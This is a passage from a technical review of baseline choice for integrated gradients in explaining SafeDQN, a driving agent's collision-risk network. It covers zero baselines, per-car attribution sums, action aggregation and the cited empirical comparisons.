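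Researchers who study the axioms do not expect them to settle which method to use. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, since in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method relies on assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They recommend that studies report the assumptions along with the scores. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that once a path is fixed, a suitable set of axioms leaves only one formula for the shares, so the open question is which path to use. Integrated gradients always uses a straight line to the input, so the remaining choice is the baseline where the line starts, and all of the axioms assume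 the baseline has already been chosen.

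## What a baseline of zeros means for a traffic scene

The zero baseline comes from image and text networks, where there are reasons to treat zeros as an absence of signal. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the network's output at the baseline should be near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself rather than a difference between two outputs. The baseline should also contain no signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input.

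A baseline image should contain no objects as well as produce a low output. A photo of a microscope can be changed very slightly so that an image network's score for "elephant" falls to zero. If that photo were the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the attributions could contain traces of the microscope. A black image avoids this problem because it is a valid image in which people see nothing, and object-recognition networks give it low scores. Random noise also contains no objects, but Sundararajan and colleagues expect a black baseline to give cleaner pictures of edges.

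For text, they use the zero embedding as the baseline. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network. No word has an embedding of all zeros, so this baseline is not a valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so an embedding of all zeros represents a complete lack of importance. In their translation network, they set the word embeddings to zero but kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

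Schmidt and colleagues also used the zero vector as the baseline for SafeDQN, without giving a reason. Neither argument automatically applies to a traffic scene, because zero in a list of positions and speeds is a particular place and a particular speed.

### What zero stands for in SafeDQN's vector

Schmidt and colleagues do not describe how they scaled the entries into the range from −1 to 1. One common method divides each entry by its largest possible value, which leaves zero unchanged. Another maps the smallest possible value to −1 and the largest to 1, so a scaled value of zero represents the midpoint of the original range.

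| Entry | Meaning of 0 after division | Meaning of 0 after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Position of another car | the ego car's own position | the same |
| Relative speed and angle of another car | same speed and direction as the ego car | the same |
| Distance of another car | contact | half the sensing radius |
| Position of a waypoint | the ego car's own position | the same |
| Ego car's speed | standing still | half the maximum speed |
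| Ego car's target speed | 0 m/s | 7 m/s |
| Lane option | closed | halfway between closed and open |

(The table assumes that relative positions, speeds and angles have ranges that are symmetric around zero.)

Under both scalings, the baseline puts every other car exactly where the ego car is. After division, the distance entry is consistent with this, and the baseline describes a pile-up of all the cars in range. After stretching, the distance entry contradicts this by putting each car half a sensing radius away. The paper calls the scaling "standardized", which in statistics usually means subtracting the average, so zero could instead be the average value of each entry.

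In a pile-up, a perfect risk estimate would be about 1 for each of the eight actions, so the sum that Schmidt and colleagues explained would be about 8. If the real situation has a summed risk of 0.8, the shares would add up to about −7.2, and the attribution would explain why the situation is safer than a pile-up. The trained network may return a very different value for the zero vector, because episodes end at the first collision and it was never trained on several cars in one place. Schmidt and colleagues don't report the estimate at zero, which a single pass through the network would give, so we don't know whether their baseline meets the first condition.

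The path from the baseline matters as well as the baseline itself. Suppose positions are scaled by dividing them by a sensing radius of 50 metres (the paper gives no figure). One car is 40 metres ahead in the same lane, and another is 20 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the left. At α = 0.5, the first is 20 metres ahead, and the second is 10 metres ahead and 1.75 metres to the left, straddling the lane marking. At α = 0.1, they are 4 metres and 2 metres ahead, so they overlap with each other and with the ego car. As α falls from 1 to 0, all the other cars and the lane waypoints move towards the ego car together. The feature for an open lane option is 1 in the real scene but 0.5 and 0.1 at these two points, values that never occur in traffic.

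After stretching, the distance and position entries along the path are also inconsistent with each other. The car 40 metres ahead has a scaled distance of 0.6. Halfway along the path this becomes 0.3, which corresponds to 32.5 metres, while the position entries put the car 20 metres ahead.

With scaling by division, relative speeds shrink in proportion to distances, so the time to contact is the same all along the path. An ego car closing at 10 metres per second on a car 40 metres ahead will reach it in 4 seconds. At α = 0.5, the distance is 20 metres and the closing speed is 5 metres per second, which again gives 4 seconds. A network that estimated risk from this time alone would return nearly the same value until just before the baseline, where cars overlap. Almost the whole difference that the shares have to add up to would arise there, in scenes that cannot exist.

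### A harmless car with the larger share

A small example shows how much depends on what zero means. Let d be a car's distance as a fraction of the sensing radius, and let the risk from one car be

risk = max(0, 1 − 2d)

The risk from a car is 1 at contact, falls to 0 at half the radius, and stays at 0 beyond that. The network adds up the risks from two cars. The car at d = 0.25 contributes 0.5, and the car at d = 0.9 contributes 0.

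Because the two risks simply add, the integrated gradient for each distance is that car's risk in the real scene minus its risk at the baseline:

| Baseline distance | Risk per car at the baseline | Share of the near car | Share of the far car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (contact) | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 (middle of the range) | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
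| 1 (edge of the range) | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

With contact as the baseline, the harmless car at d = 0.9 has the larger share by magnitude, because moving a car from contact to d = 0.9 removes more risk than moving it to d = 0.25. This correctly measures how much each car's distance lowers the risk from that baseline, but someone looking for the source of danger would pick the wrong car. With a baseline at the edge of the range, the near car gets the whole risk of 0.5 and the far car gets nothing.

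The middle of the range gives the same result as the edge. Zero would therefore be a sensible baseline for that entry in this example if SafeDQN's developers stretched the distance, but a bad one if they divided it. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) repeated an experiment of this kind on images of handwritten digits. Tan shifted every pixel value by 0.5 and adjusted the network's first layer to match. The attributions stayed the same when the zero baseline was also shifted by 0.5, but changed when it stayed at 0.

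Ranking the cars by signed share reduces the problem somewhat, because −0.5 is greater than −1 and the near car still comes first. This order holds with any common baseline if the network applies the same risk function to each car and adds the results. If the network instead returned the higher of the two risks, the near car would get −0.5 and the far car 0, so the far car would come first. This is because the near car determines the output all along the path.

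With contact as the baseline, the difference that multiplies the average slope is generally small for close cars and large for distant ones. A close car therefore needs a much steeper average slope to get as much attribution as a distant one. In SafeDQN's pictures, close cars often had the highest importance, so either their slopes were steep enough or the network did not treat zero as contact.

### When zero means "no car"

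The zero baseline can be much better than it looks. SafeDQN's networks take a vector of fixed length, but the number of cars in range changes, so some slots must sometimes be empty. If the software fills empty slots with zeros, such slots appear throughout training, and the network learns to treat five zeros as an absent car.

In the driving simulator highway-env, each observation has a constant number of rows, and rows without a car are placeholders of zeros, according to highway-env's *Observations*. Each row also has an entry called presence, which is 1 for a real car and 0 for a placeholder, so that the network can tell an absent car from one at zero offset. highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.observation* scales the values before filling the missing rows. In the opposite order, scaling could have changed the zeros to other values.

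Other developers chose the opposite convention. In *Default observation values for non present features*, a thread on the forum for the driving-research tools CommonRoad, Annabel asked about the constant values her trained models received for absent cars. A developer replied that the software fills in a fake car at the limit of the sensing range, with a relative speed of zero, to allow for cars hidden from view, and that a relative position of zero would mean a collision. But Annabel had noticed that the constants differed between models and corresponded to 0.0 after each model's own scaling. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and they show how easily a zero in metres is confused with a zero at the network's input.

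It is unknown how SafeDQN fills empty slots, because Schmidt and colleagues do not mention them. They cite Driver Dojo in connection with their simulation environment, but Rietsch and colleagues state only that its traffic observation covers a fixed radius and has 6n entries, where n depends on the configuration. Their guide to the code doesn't describe how empty slots are filled either. Driver Dojo's rule might not apply to SafeDQN anyway, because SafeDQN has five numbers per car and Driver Dojo has six.

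Even with zero filling, the path has a problem. The baseline is now an empty slot, but the next points on the line describe a car very close to the ego car. Adding a presence entry p to the example shows what follows:

risk = p × max(0, 1 − 2d)

The baseline has p = 0 and d = 0, and a real car has p = 1. Along the path from the baseline to the real input, p rises from 0 to 1 while the distance d grows from 0, which means contact, to its real value.

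| Car | Share of presence | Share of distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (d = 0.25) | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Far (d = 0.9) | +0.28 | −0.28 | 0 |

The sums for the two cars are exactly right, 0.5 and 0, and we no longer need to worry about the sign. The far car's individual entries still have sizeable shares, because the path takes that car through a region where it would be dangerous. These shares cancel only if we add them with their signs. They also cancel exactly because the two cars don't interact. In a network where one car's position changes the effect of another, the phantom cars along the path could affect each other's shares.

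SafeDQN's description lists no presence entry, and without one the network can't distinguish an empty slot from a car in exactly the ego car's position. This would hardly matter during training, since a perfect overlap almost never happens. But the risk estimate would have to jump from none when the slot's entries are all zero to high when they are close to zero, which a trained network can only approximate with a steep slope. Integrated gradients would then need many steps to measure it.

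### Entries that are zero in the real scene

Integrated gradients assigns no attribution to an entry that equals its baseline value, so with a baseline of zeros it cannot show the influence of any entry that is zero in the real scene.

A car straight ahead has a sideways offset of 0, the same as the baseline, so the offset gets no attribution. The network may still rely heavily on it, because the same car one lane over would be much less dangerous. If the car matches the ego car's speed, its relative speed is also 0 and gets no attribution. The same is true of a closed lane option if the software leaves it unscaled, so the attribution can't show that the risk is high because the agent has no lane to escape to. The car's distance and forward position can still receive attribution for the danger it poses. The explanation is then incomplete, but a viewer who looks only at the whole car's score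 would not notice.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe the same failure in medicine. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, low values can be the symptom, because they show that normal muscle contractions are missing. A baseline of zeros then matches the symptom, so the attributions vanish in the region a doctor would want to see.

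For one class of networks, the zero baseline also removes the advantage of integrated gradients over gradient times input. In most networks, each unit adds a constant, its bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose a ReLU network has no biases. If we multiply all its inputs by a positive number α, every weighted sum is multiplied by α. ReLU passes the factor on, since ReLU(αz) = α × ReLU(z). So the output is multiplied by α too:

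F(αx) = α × F(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i gives

α × ∂F/∂x_i (at αx) = α × ∂F/∂x_i (at x)

The slope is therefore the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input, and its average is simply the slope at the input:

IG_i(x) = x_i × ∂F(x)/∂x_i

One gradient computation is enough to find the shares, and the first of the two baseline conditions holds because F(0) = 0. For instance, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) has slopes 2 and −1 at the input (1, 1), so the shares are 2 and −1, which add up to the output of 1.

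Such a network would make a poor risk estimator, at least with scaling by division, because doubling every entry would double the risk even though it moves all the cars further away. Even the function max(0, 1 − 2d) needs a bias, the 1, and with it the two methods give different results. Gradient times input gives −0.5 to the near car and 0 to the far one, where the function is flat. Integrated gradients from contact gives −0.5 and −1. The far car's −1 comes entirely from the first part of the path, where the car is closer than half the radius. Schmidt and colleagues do not mention removing biases, and standard network layers have them, so SafeDQN's attributions are probably not just gradient times input.

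### How baselines compare in tests

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared baselines on tables of measurements, which resemble SafeDQN's vector more than images do. They used five datasets with between 11 and 561 features: motion sensors like those in phones, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam, and the reoffending scores of the COMPAS system. They combined each baseline with four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, which they applied to a network with one hidden layer. To score an attribution, they replaced the features that had the highest shares with random noise and measured the drop in the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A steep drop means that the model relied on those features.

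A constant baseline did about as well as the best alternatives, which were the average over a sample of training data, a blurred version of the input, and the input with normally distributed noise. Values drawn evenly from each feature's range and the data point furthest from the input both did badly as baselines, often failing to beat a random one. The researchers suggest that baselines work better the closer they are to the distribution of the data. No baseline was best in every case, and on the fraud data all of them performed equally well.

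This result seems to favour zeros, but it may not transfer to SafeDQN. Haug and colleagues standardised their continuous features to an average of zero, so if their constant was zero, as in the example they give, it stood for a typical value rather than an extreme one. They warn that when a feature is a category coded from 0 to 3, code 0 is a category like any other, and a zero baseline would make the attributions meaningless. Their results therefore support a typical value as a baseline, whatever number encodes it. Their test also replaces features without regard to their interactions, which is a serious limitation when position and distance describe the same car.

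Geiger and colleagues ask more of a baseline than a low output. Under what they call basic missingness, the network finds no evidence for the disease in the baseline. Semantic missingness also requires a plausible image that stays close to the real one. A counterfactual baseline, a synthetic healthy version of the patient's own image, is meant to satisfy all of this. They generated such images with two kinds of model, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a diffusion model, and compared the attributions with the regions that experts had marked as diseased. The table gives the fraction of the attribution that fell outside those regions:

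| Baseline | Oesophagus pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Blurred image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 50 training images (expected gradients) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Average of healthy images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Healthy version, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

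The healthy versions were best or nearly best on all three datasets, but their gains over zeros were modest, and most of the attribution still fell outside the marked regions. On the brain scans, where a black background means nothing is there, zeros beat every other standard baseline.

How much this proves depends on the measure. A network may use information outside the marked region, and the measure would then give a lower score to an attribution that correctly included it. Geiger and colleagues also tried removing the pixels with the highest shares, as Haug and colleagues had done with features. An attribution map restricted to the marked region should have done well on this test but did not on any dataset, so they stopped treating the test as a measure of quality in their setting.

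Using a generated baseline is also partly circular, because the generator limits where the attribution can fall. If it changes only the diseased region, every pixel elsewhere equals its baseline value and must get an attribution of 0. Geiger and colleagues prove this for a perfect counterfactual and present it as an advantage. However, the plain difference between the image and its healthy version, without any gradients, had between 0.87 and 0.97 of its mass outside the marked regions, so most of the improvement came from the network's gradients.

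### Alternatives for a traffic scene

The average of the training data worked well as a baseline for Haug and colleagues, but in traffic it can describe a scene as impossible as the one the zero vector describes after stretching. If cars are as often ahead as behind and as often to the left as to the right, their average relative position is the ego car's own position, yet their average distance might be 25 metres. The averages of the lane options would also be fractions.

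Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, samples many baselines from the training data, computes integrated gradients for each and averages the attributions rather than the scenes themselves. The averaged attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over the sampled scenes, so they explain why this situation is riskier or safer than usual. If the baseline distances in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk per car is 0.25. The near car gets +0.25 and the far car −0.25, which makes sense as a comparison with normal traffic but gives both cars the same magnitude.

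The computation grows with the number of baselines. With 50 samples, as Geiger and colleagues used, and 100 steps each, one attribution takes 5,000 gradients, which is practical for SafeDQN's small network in an analysis after the drive. A worse problem is that the path between two unrelated real scenes can include impossible ones. For example, a slot may hold a car 25 metres behind the ego car in the sampled scene and one 20 metres ahead in the scene being explained, so the straight line between them passes through the ego car.

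Tan tries to make "no information" measurable with a maximum entropy baseline, the input for which a classifier's probabilities are spread as evenly as possible over the classes. He finds it by starting from some input and repeatedly changing it to increase the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how even they are. He can then use the same baseline for every explanation of that network. In his experiments, zero worked well as a baseline when the most uncertain input was near zero, and less well when it wasn't.

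His new maximum entropy baseline scored higher than zeros on a small digit network, 0.321 against 0.272. On a larger network for photographs, Gaussian noise scored 0.451, slightly ahead of the new baseline at 0.445, and zeros scored 0.383. The test uses entropy and replaces pixels with the maximum entropy baseline, so it may favour that baseline.

The method doesn't fit a risk estimator without changes, because Q_C returns eight costs, not probabilities over classes. If we converted the costs into probabilities anyway, the entropy would be highest whenever all eight actions are equally risky, even if every action ends in a crash. Searching for the input with the lowest Q_C would at least find a low risk estimate, but the result could be an arbitrary vector that the network wrongly scores as low-risk, like the microscope with an elephant score of zero.

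An empty road seems the most natural baseline. It keeps the ego car, the waypoints and the lane options and removes only the other cars, much as Sundararajan and colleagues removed the words of a sentence and kept its markers. SafeDQN's cost counts only collisions, and its agent can't leave the road, so the true risk on an empty road is close to 0, apart from the risk from cars that come into range later. This baseline also comes close to the semantic missingness of Geiger and colleagues, because it is a plausible scene that differs from the real one no more than necessary. All the shares go to the other cars and add up to the network's estimate of the risk from traffic.

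The drawback is that the ego car's entries get no share of the attribution. If the risk is high because the ego car is driving at 14 metres per second towards a queue, the queue will get the attribution and the speed will get none. The analyst also needs to know which values stand for an absent car in training, and whether the network's estimate for the empty road is near 0. Even if zeros stand for an absent car, the path still begins with phantom cars next to the ego car.

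A variant avoids most of these phantoms by moving each car straight outwards to the edge of the sensing range. The path brings the cars in to their real positions, so no car comes closer than it really is. In the example, this is the baseline d = 1, with shares of +0.5 and 0. This baseline compares the scene with distant traffic rather than an empty road, and the cars may still cross a verge or a building along the path. Paths that follow recorded trajectories, which a later section describes, can avoid that too.

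## From scores for single numbers to one score for each car

Integrated gradients divides one output among the individual entries of the observation vector. SafeDQN's risk network has eight outputs, one for each action, and people reading an explanation want to know about cars rather than entries. Schmidt and colleagues therefore added up the risk estimates of the eight actions before the attribution, and afterwards added up the shares of the five entries that describe each car. Either addition can change which car ranks as most important.

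### Adding up the risk of eight actions

Schmidt and colleagues treat the sum of the eight estimates as one assessment of the whole situation. Dividing that sum by eight gives the risk of picking the next action at random and then driving as safely as possible. But the agent does not pick at random, so actions it would never take can dominate the explanation.

Suppose keeping the lane has a risk of 0.05, all from car B ahead, and changing to the left lane has a risk of 0.60, all from car A, which is coming up on the left. For simplicity, assume the other six actions have no risk and every output is 0 at the baseline.

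| Output to explain | Share of car A | Share of car B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of keeping the lane | 0 | 0.05 |
| Risk of changing left | 0.60 | 0 |
| Sum over all actions | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Changing left minus keeping the lane | +0.60 | −0.05 |

The summed score ranks A far above B, but if the agent keeps its lane, only B contributes to its risk. Someone who sees A highlighted may conclude that A is about to hit the agent, when A is only the reason not to change lanes.

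The sum also depends on how the designers divided up the actions. Six of SafeDQN's eight actions keep the car in its lane; five of these set a target speed and the sixth is "do nothing". If a car ahead adds 0.10 to the risk of each of these six actions, its summed share is 0.60. A car on the left that adds 0.50 to the risk of one lane change gets 0.50 and comes second. With two target speeds instead of five, the car ahead would get 0.30 in the same traffic and come second instead.

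The sum can also be misleading as a measure of danger. If seven actions lead to a certain and immediate crash and braking has a risk of 0.01, the sum is 7.01 out of a maximum of 8, even though the agent can avoid the crash by braking. The risk network's training target uses the smallest estimate as the value of a situation, which here is 0.01. An analyst who wants one number for the situation could explain the estimate for the safest action instead of the sum.

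The sum is still useful to a developer who wants to know which cars affect the risk network at all, because a single attribution gives an overview, including cars that only rule out actions. But it is misleading if a viewer takes it for an explanation of the action that the agent chose.

### One action, or the difference between two

Because integrated gradients is linear, the alternatives need little extra work. An analyst can compute the attributions of the eight outputs separately and keep them in a table with one row per action. The attribution of any sum, average or difference of outputs is then the same sum, average or difference of the table's rows. With 100 steps along the path, the table takes 800 gradient computations instead of 100, which is still little computation for a network of SafeDQN's size.

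The row for the chosen action explains the risk the agent is taking, and the difference between two rows explains why one action is riskier than another. In the example, changing left is riskier than keeping the lane by 0.55. A contributes +0.60 to this difference, and B contributes −0.05 because changing lanes would get the agent away from B. SafeDQN trades risk against utility, so the most useful comparison may be between the chosen action and the safest one, which shows which cars account for the extra risk the agent accepted.

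Taking a difference also removes part of the baseline problem. If the zero vector describes a pile-up, a perfect network returns about 1 for every action there. The difference between two actions is then about 0 at the baseline, so the shares add up to the difference in the real scene. But the path still runs through scenes in which cars overlap, so individual shares can come from situations that never occur.

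Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, avoid an artificial baseline. Their agent first predicts features of what follows each action, such as its energy use or the time it will spend in some region. A second network, the combining function, turns these predictions into the value of the action. To explain why the agent prefers action a to action b, Lin et al. apply integrated gradients to the combining function, with the predictions for b as the baseline and the predictions for a as the input. Both ends of the path are then predictions about the same real situation, and the predicted features' shares add up to the difference in value between the two actions.

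The current SafeDQN cannot use this method. Its risk network receives the same observation vector for every action, so the baseline and the input would be identical and every share would be 0. The designers would have to add an intermediate layer of predictions, such as the smallest gap to each car over the next few seconds.

Researchers disagree about how specific an explanation should be to one action. *Explain Your Move* (2019) presents SARFA, a method that perturbs one feature at a time and gives it a high score only if the change alters the agent's preference for the chosen action and leaves its relative preferences among the other actions mostly unchanged. A feature that affects all actions equally gets a low score, as does one that mainly affects the other actions. By this standard, the sum over actions is close to the worst output to explain, since it gives the highest scores to features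 with large effects on many actions.

The standard is better suited to explaining why one action was chosen over another than to showing which cars are dangerous. A car that adds 0.30 to the risk of all eight actions does not change how their risks compare, so it gets 0 in every difference between two actions. It may still be the most dangerous car on the road, and a safety reviewer would want to see it. The attribution for the chosen action alone gives the car 0.30.

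Explaining single actions has produced odd results too. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows a grid game in which an agent collects food, and labels each piece of food near the agent with the action to which it contributes most. SARFA labels all the food in the west with going west, while integrated gradients labels some food with an action that cannot reach it. The comparison relies on visual inspection and assumes that the agent's network uses the food sensibly. If the network has learned a strange dependence, the labels from integrated gradients that look wrong are accurate.

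### Why adding up a car's entries is legitimate

Schmidt and colleagues call the sum of a car's five shares the per-car risk saliency. Sundararajan and colleagues had already done something similar for images, adding the shares of each pixel's colour channels. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, they reported that pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs −3%.

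Completeness ensures that such sums account for the whole output, but this is true for any grouping of the entries. The sum for a car has a stronger justification, because it equals the share that integrated gradients would give the car if the car were a single input.

To prove this, give each car one number t, the fraction of the way that its entries have moved from their baseline values to their real ones. At t = 0 the car's five entries are at the baseline, and at t = 1 they have their real values. The ego car, the waypoints and the lane options get such a number as well. The network's output then becomes a function of these few numbers:

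H(t_A, t_B, …) = F(the vector in which each group has moved by its own fraction t)

Now apply integrated gradients to H, from all zeros to all ones. The difference between input and baseline is 1 for every group, so car A's share is simply the average slope of H in t_A along the line on which all the fractions equal α:

IG_A(H) = ∫₀¹ ∂H/∂t_A dα

Increasing t_A moves all of A's entries at once, each at the speed x_i − x′_i. By the chain rule, with i running over the entries of car A,

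∂H/∂t_A = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i

When all the fractions equal α, the vector is x′ + α(x − x′), a point on the original straight line. Averaging both sides over α gives

IG_A(H) = Σ_i IG_i(x)

The right-hand side is the sum of the shares of A's entries, which completes the proof. The proof works because, at each point on the path, every entry of a car has moved the same fraction of the way from its baseline value to its actual value, so a single number t describes the whole car's progress. If the path changed all the distances first and then all the speeds, no single t would describe a car's progress.

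The result also holds for larger groups. The score of a queue of three cars is the sum of the three cars' scores, whether an analyst treats it as one object or three.

Another consequence is that the choice of axes does not affect the sum of the shares for a car's position. Suppose the designers measured another car's relative position along north and east instead of along the ego car's own axes, and changed the network's formula to match. The two coordinates' shares would change, but their sum would stay the same. A straight line stays straight when the axes rotate, so H is the same function as before.

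### Position and distance

The sum also partly solves the problem of redundant entries. In the earlier example of a car at x′ = 0.3, y′ = 0.4 and d = 0.5, one network used the distance entry and the other computed the distance from the position, so their shares for single entries differed. The car's total is −0.5 for both networks.

This agreement depends on the scaling. If the software divides each entry by its largest value, moving a car by the fraction t multiplies both its position and its distance by t, so the two still match. Networks that agree on all matching vectors therefore have the same function H, and each car's score is the same in all of them.

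If the software instead rescales the distance to run from −1 to 1, the distance of 0.5 becomes 0, which is also its baseline value. The car's score is then 0 for the first network but still −0.5 for the second. Since SafeDQN's scaling is unknown, we cannot tell whether the redundancy affects its scores.

### Interactions and the number of entries

Treating a car as one input does not make its score independent of how many numbers describe it. Suppose that car A is a danger only if it is close and approaching fast, and only if car B blocks the way out. A simple risk estimate of this kind is

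F = a₁ × a₂ × b

where a₁ is A's proximity, a₂ its closing speed and b the degree to which B blocks the escape. All three are 1 in the real scene and 0 at the baseline. At the point α of the path, the slope in each entry is the product of the other two, α², whose average is 1/3. Each entry gets a third of the risk, so car A gets 2/3 and car B gets 1/3.

Yet removing either car would remove the whole risk. The Shapley value with cars as players treats them equally and gives each one half.

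The function H explains the difference. With cars as inputs, the estimate is t_A² × t_B, because A's two entries grow together. Integrated gradients divides a product in proportion to the exponents, which are 2 and 1 here. If the designers had put a₁ × a₂ into the vector as a single entry called "threat", both exponents would be 1 and each car would get half the credit. So the credit a car gets for an interaction depends partly on how many numbers represent its contribution.

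Sundararajan and Najmi use the same product to criticise Deep SHAP, a method that applies the Shapley value layer by layer inside a network. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then the result by x₃, the method gives 1/4 to x₁, 1/4 to x₂ and 1/2 to x₃. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets 1/2 instead. They object that the attributions violate symmetry and depend on how the network arranges the computation. This objection is weaker when an analyst groups the entries by car, because the division of traffic into cars does not depend on the network.

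In SafeDQN, every car has the same number of entries, so the format alone doesn't favor any car. The network may still use several entries of one car and only one of another in the same interaction. The format does matter when comparing cars with the rest of the vector, because a lane option, for example, is a single entry. If risk is the product of a car's proximity, its closing speed and a closed escape lane, the car gets two thirds of the attribution and the lane gets one third.

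None of this arises if the risks from different cars add up. Each car's score is then the change in its own risk between the baseline and the real scene, however many entries describe it. Nobody has reported how strongly the cars interact in SafeDQN's risk network. An analyst could check by computing Shapley values over cars and comparing them with the integrated gradients scores. Each car's entries would be set either all to their real values or all to their baseline values, so ten cars would form only 1,024 groups, far fewer than if their 50 entries were varied separately.

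### Shares that cancel

Adding five signed numbers can hide most of what they contain. Compare two cars:

| | Car C | Car D |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the entries | +0.30, −0.28, +0.02, 0, 0 | +0.02 five times |
| Positive total | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Negative total | −0.28 | 0 |
| Sum (per-car saliency) | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| Sum of magnitudes | 0.60 | 0.10 |

D matters more than C when scored by the signed sum, but C matters six times as much as D when scored by the sum of magnitudes. The proof above supports the signed sum, because it is the car's share when the car is treated as a unit, and because these scores add up to a known amount of risk, which sums of magnitudes do not.

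Whether the cancellation loses information depends on its cause. Car C could be very close but pulling away, so its position raises the estimate and its relative speed lowers it. A net score near zero then fairly summarizes the car's contribution at this moment. But it hides the fact that the low score depends on the car continuing to pull away, and a safety reviewer might well want to know what happens if that car brakes.

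In other cases the cancelling shares are artefacts, and the signed sum removes them. The previous section's harmless distant car added no risk, but summing the magnitudes of its shares, +0.28 and −0.28, would have given it a score of 0.56. Redundant entries can have the same effect. A network could add d to its estimate and subtract the distance computed from the position, which makes no difference in any real scene. At the position used above, the shares would be +0.5, −0.18 and −0.32, which add up to 0 but have a total magnitude of 1.

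Neither number alone separates these cases, so it is better to report the positive total, the negative total and the sum for each car. In their study of a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues coloured positive shares green and negative shares red. The inside of a lesion had negative shares and its edge had positive ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. If they had summed the shares over each lesion, the two parts would have partly cancelled and hidden this pattern.

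SafeDQN's picture colours cars on a scale from black or dark purple for unimportant to orange for important. Schmidt and colleagues do not say whether the colour represents the signed sum or its size. If it is the signed sum, a car that strongly lowers the estimate would look as unimportant as a car with no effect, or even less important. Choosing the signed sum or its size can also reverse the order of near and distant cars if zero means contact, as in the previous section's example.

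Lin and colleagues shorten the list for a comparison of two actions without mixing the signs. They separate the contributions that favour the preferred action from those against it, then take the favourable ones, largest first, until their total exceeds the total of the unfavourable ones. The result, called a minimal sufficient explanation, is the smallest set of favourable contributions that can do this.

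The same procedure would work for cars. Suppose overtaking is riskier than braking by 0.20, with contributions of +0.30, +0.10, +0.05 and −0.25 from four cars. The first car alone outweighs the −0.25, so it is enough to explain the comparison, and the viewer can ignore the other two cars with positive contributions. This is a drawback in safety work, because a car that isn't needed for the explanation may still be dangerous.

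### The shares that a picture of cars does not show

The per-car scores don't add up to the whole difference in risk. The ego car's own entries, the waypoints and the lane options also receive shares, and SafeDQN's picture has no place for them. Suppose the estimate is 0.60 above its value at the baseline, divided as follows:

| Part of the vector | Share |
|---|---|
| All other cars together | 0.15 |
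| Ego car | 0.35 |
| Waypoints | 0.08 |
| Lane options | 0.02 |

Other cars account for a quarter of the risk here. If the software sets the colours relative to the highest score in the scene, the car with that score will still appear bright orange, and a viewer will have no reason to suspect that the ego car's speed mattered more than all the other cars combined. Schmidt and colleagues do not describe how they set the colour scale.

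SafeDQN trained a separate agent on each scenario, with a fixed road layout and the ego car's x and y coordinates in the observation vector. A risk network can therefore learn that crashes tend to happen at a certain place, such as the entry to the roundabout, and raise its estimate there regardless of the traffic. This might work well on the training road and fail on any other. The attribution would then give x and y a large share, but a picture that colours only the other cars would not show it.

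Showing the four group totals next to the picture would solve this without another run of integrated gradients, which already computes all the shares. The same proof justifies the group totals and the car scores, because it applies to any set of entries.

### What the pictures of SafeDQN showed

The published example is a scene from the roundabout. A green rectangle in the centre marks the ego car, and a dotted green line marks its chosen action. The colour of the rectangle around each other car gives that car's score for the summed risk, so the colours do not explain the risk of the chosen action in particular.

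Schmidt and colleagues also noticed that the estimates were rather sensitive to small changes in the observation, which a later section discusses. Their main finding, mentioned earlier, was that many of the agents relied on nearby cars that might cross their path.

The researchers based this claim on looking at pictures. The paper does not say how many of the 24 standard-version agents "many" refers to, how many scenes the researchers inspected or how they chose those scenes. It also doesn't define which cars count as close. If four of the ten cars in range are close, random scores would put a close car first in 40% of scenes. Without a count, we can't compare the agents with that figure.

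The description is also hard to prove wrong. In a roundabout, almost every car might cross the agent's path at some point, so almost any highlighted car fits. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers explain reinforcement learning agents with saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a network. They concluded that these explanations are often unfalsifiable and can be highly subjective. They proposed turning each explanation into a hypothesis about what the agent will do if the situation changes, then testing it by changing the situation. After trying this with three types of saliency map on Atari video games, they recommended using the maps to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it.

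By that standard, SafeDQN's pictures are the exploratory step. They suggest a testable hypothesis, that moving a nearby car out of the agent's path should lower Q_C by more than moving a distant car does. Schmidt and colleagues did not report such a test. Even without statistics, a single picture in which a relevant car was overlooked or an irrelevant one highlighted would have been more informative than the reassuring ones, because it would have given developers a specific scene to investigate.

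### Scores for objects in images

The idea of scoring whole objects is older than SafeDQN. It comes from agents that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, for which the usual explanation was the gradient of the chosen action's value with respect to each pixel. The resulting maps showed vague bright regions. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed object saliency maps instead. They paint over one object with the background colour, run the network again and record the change:

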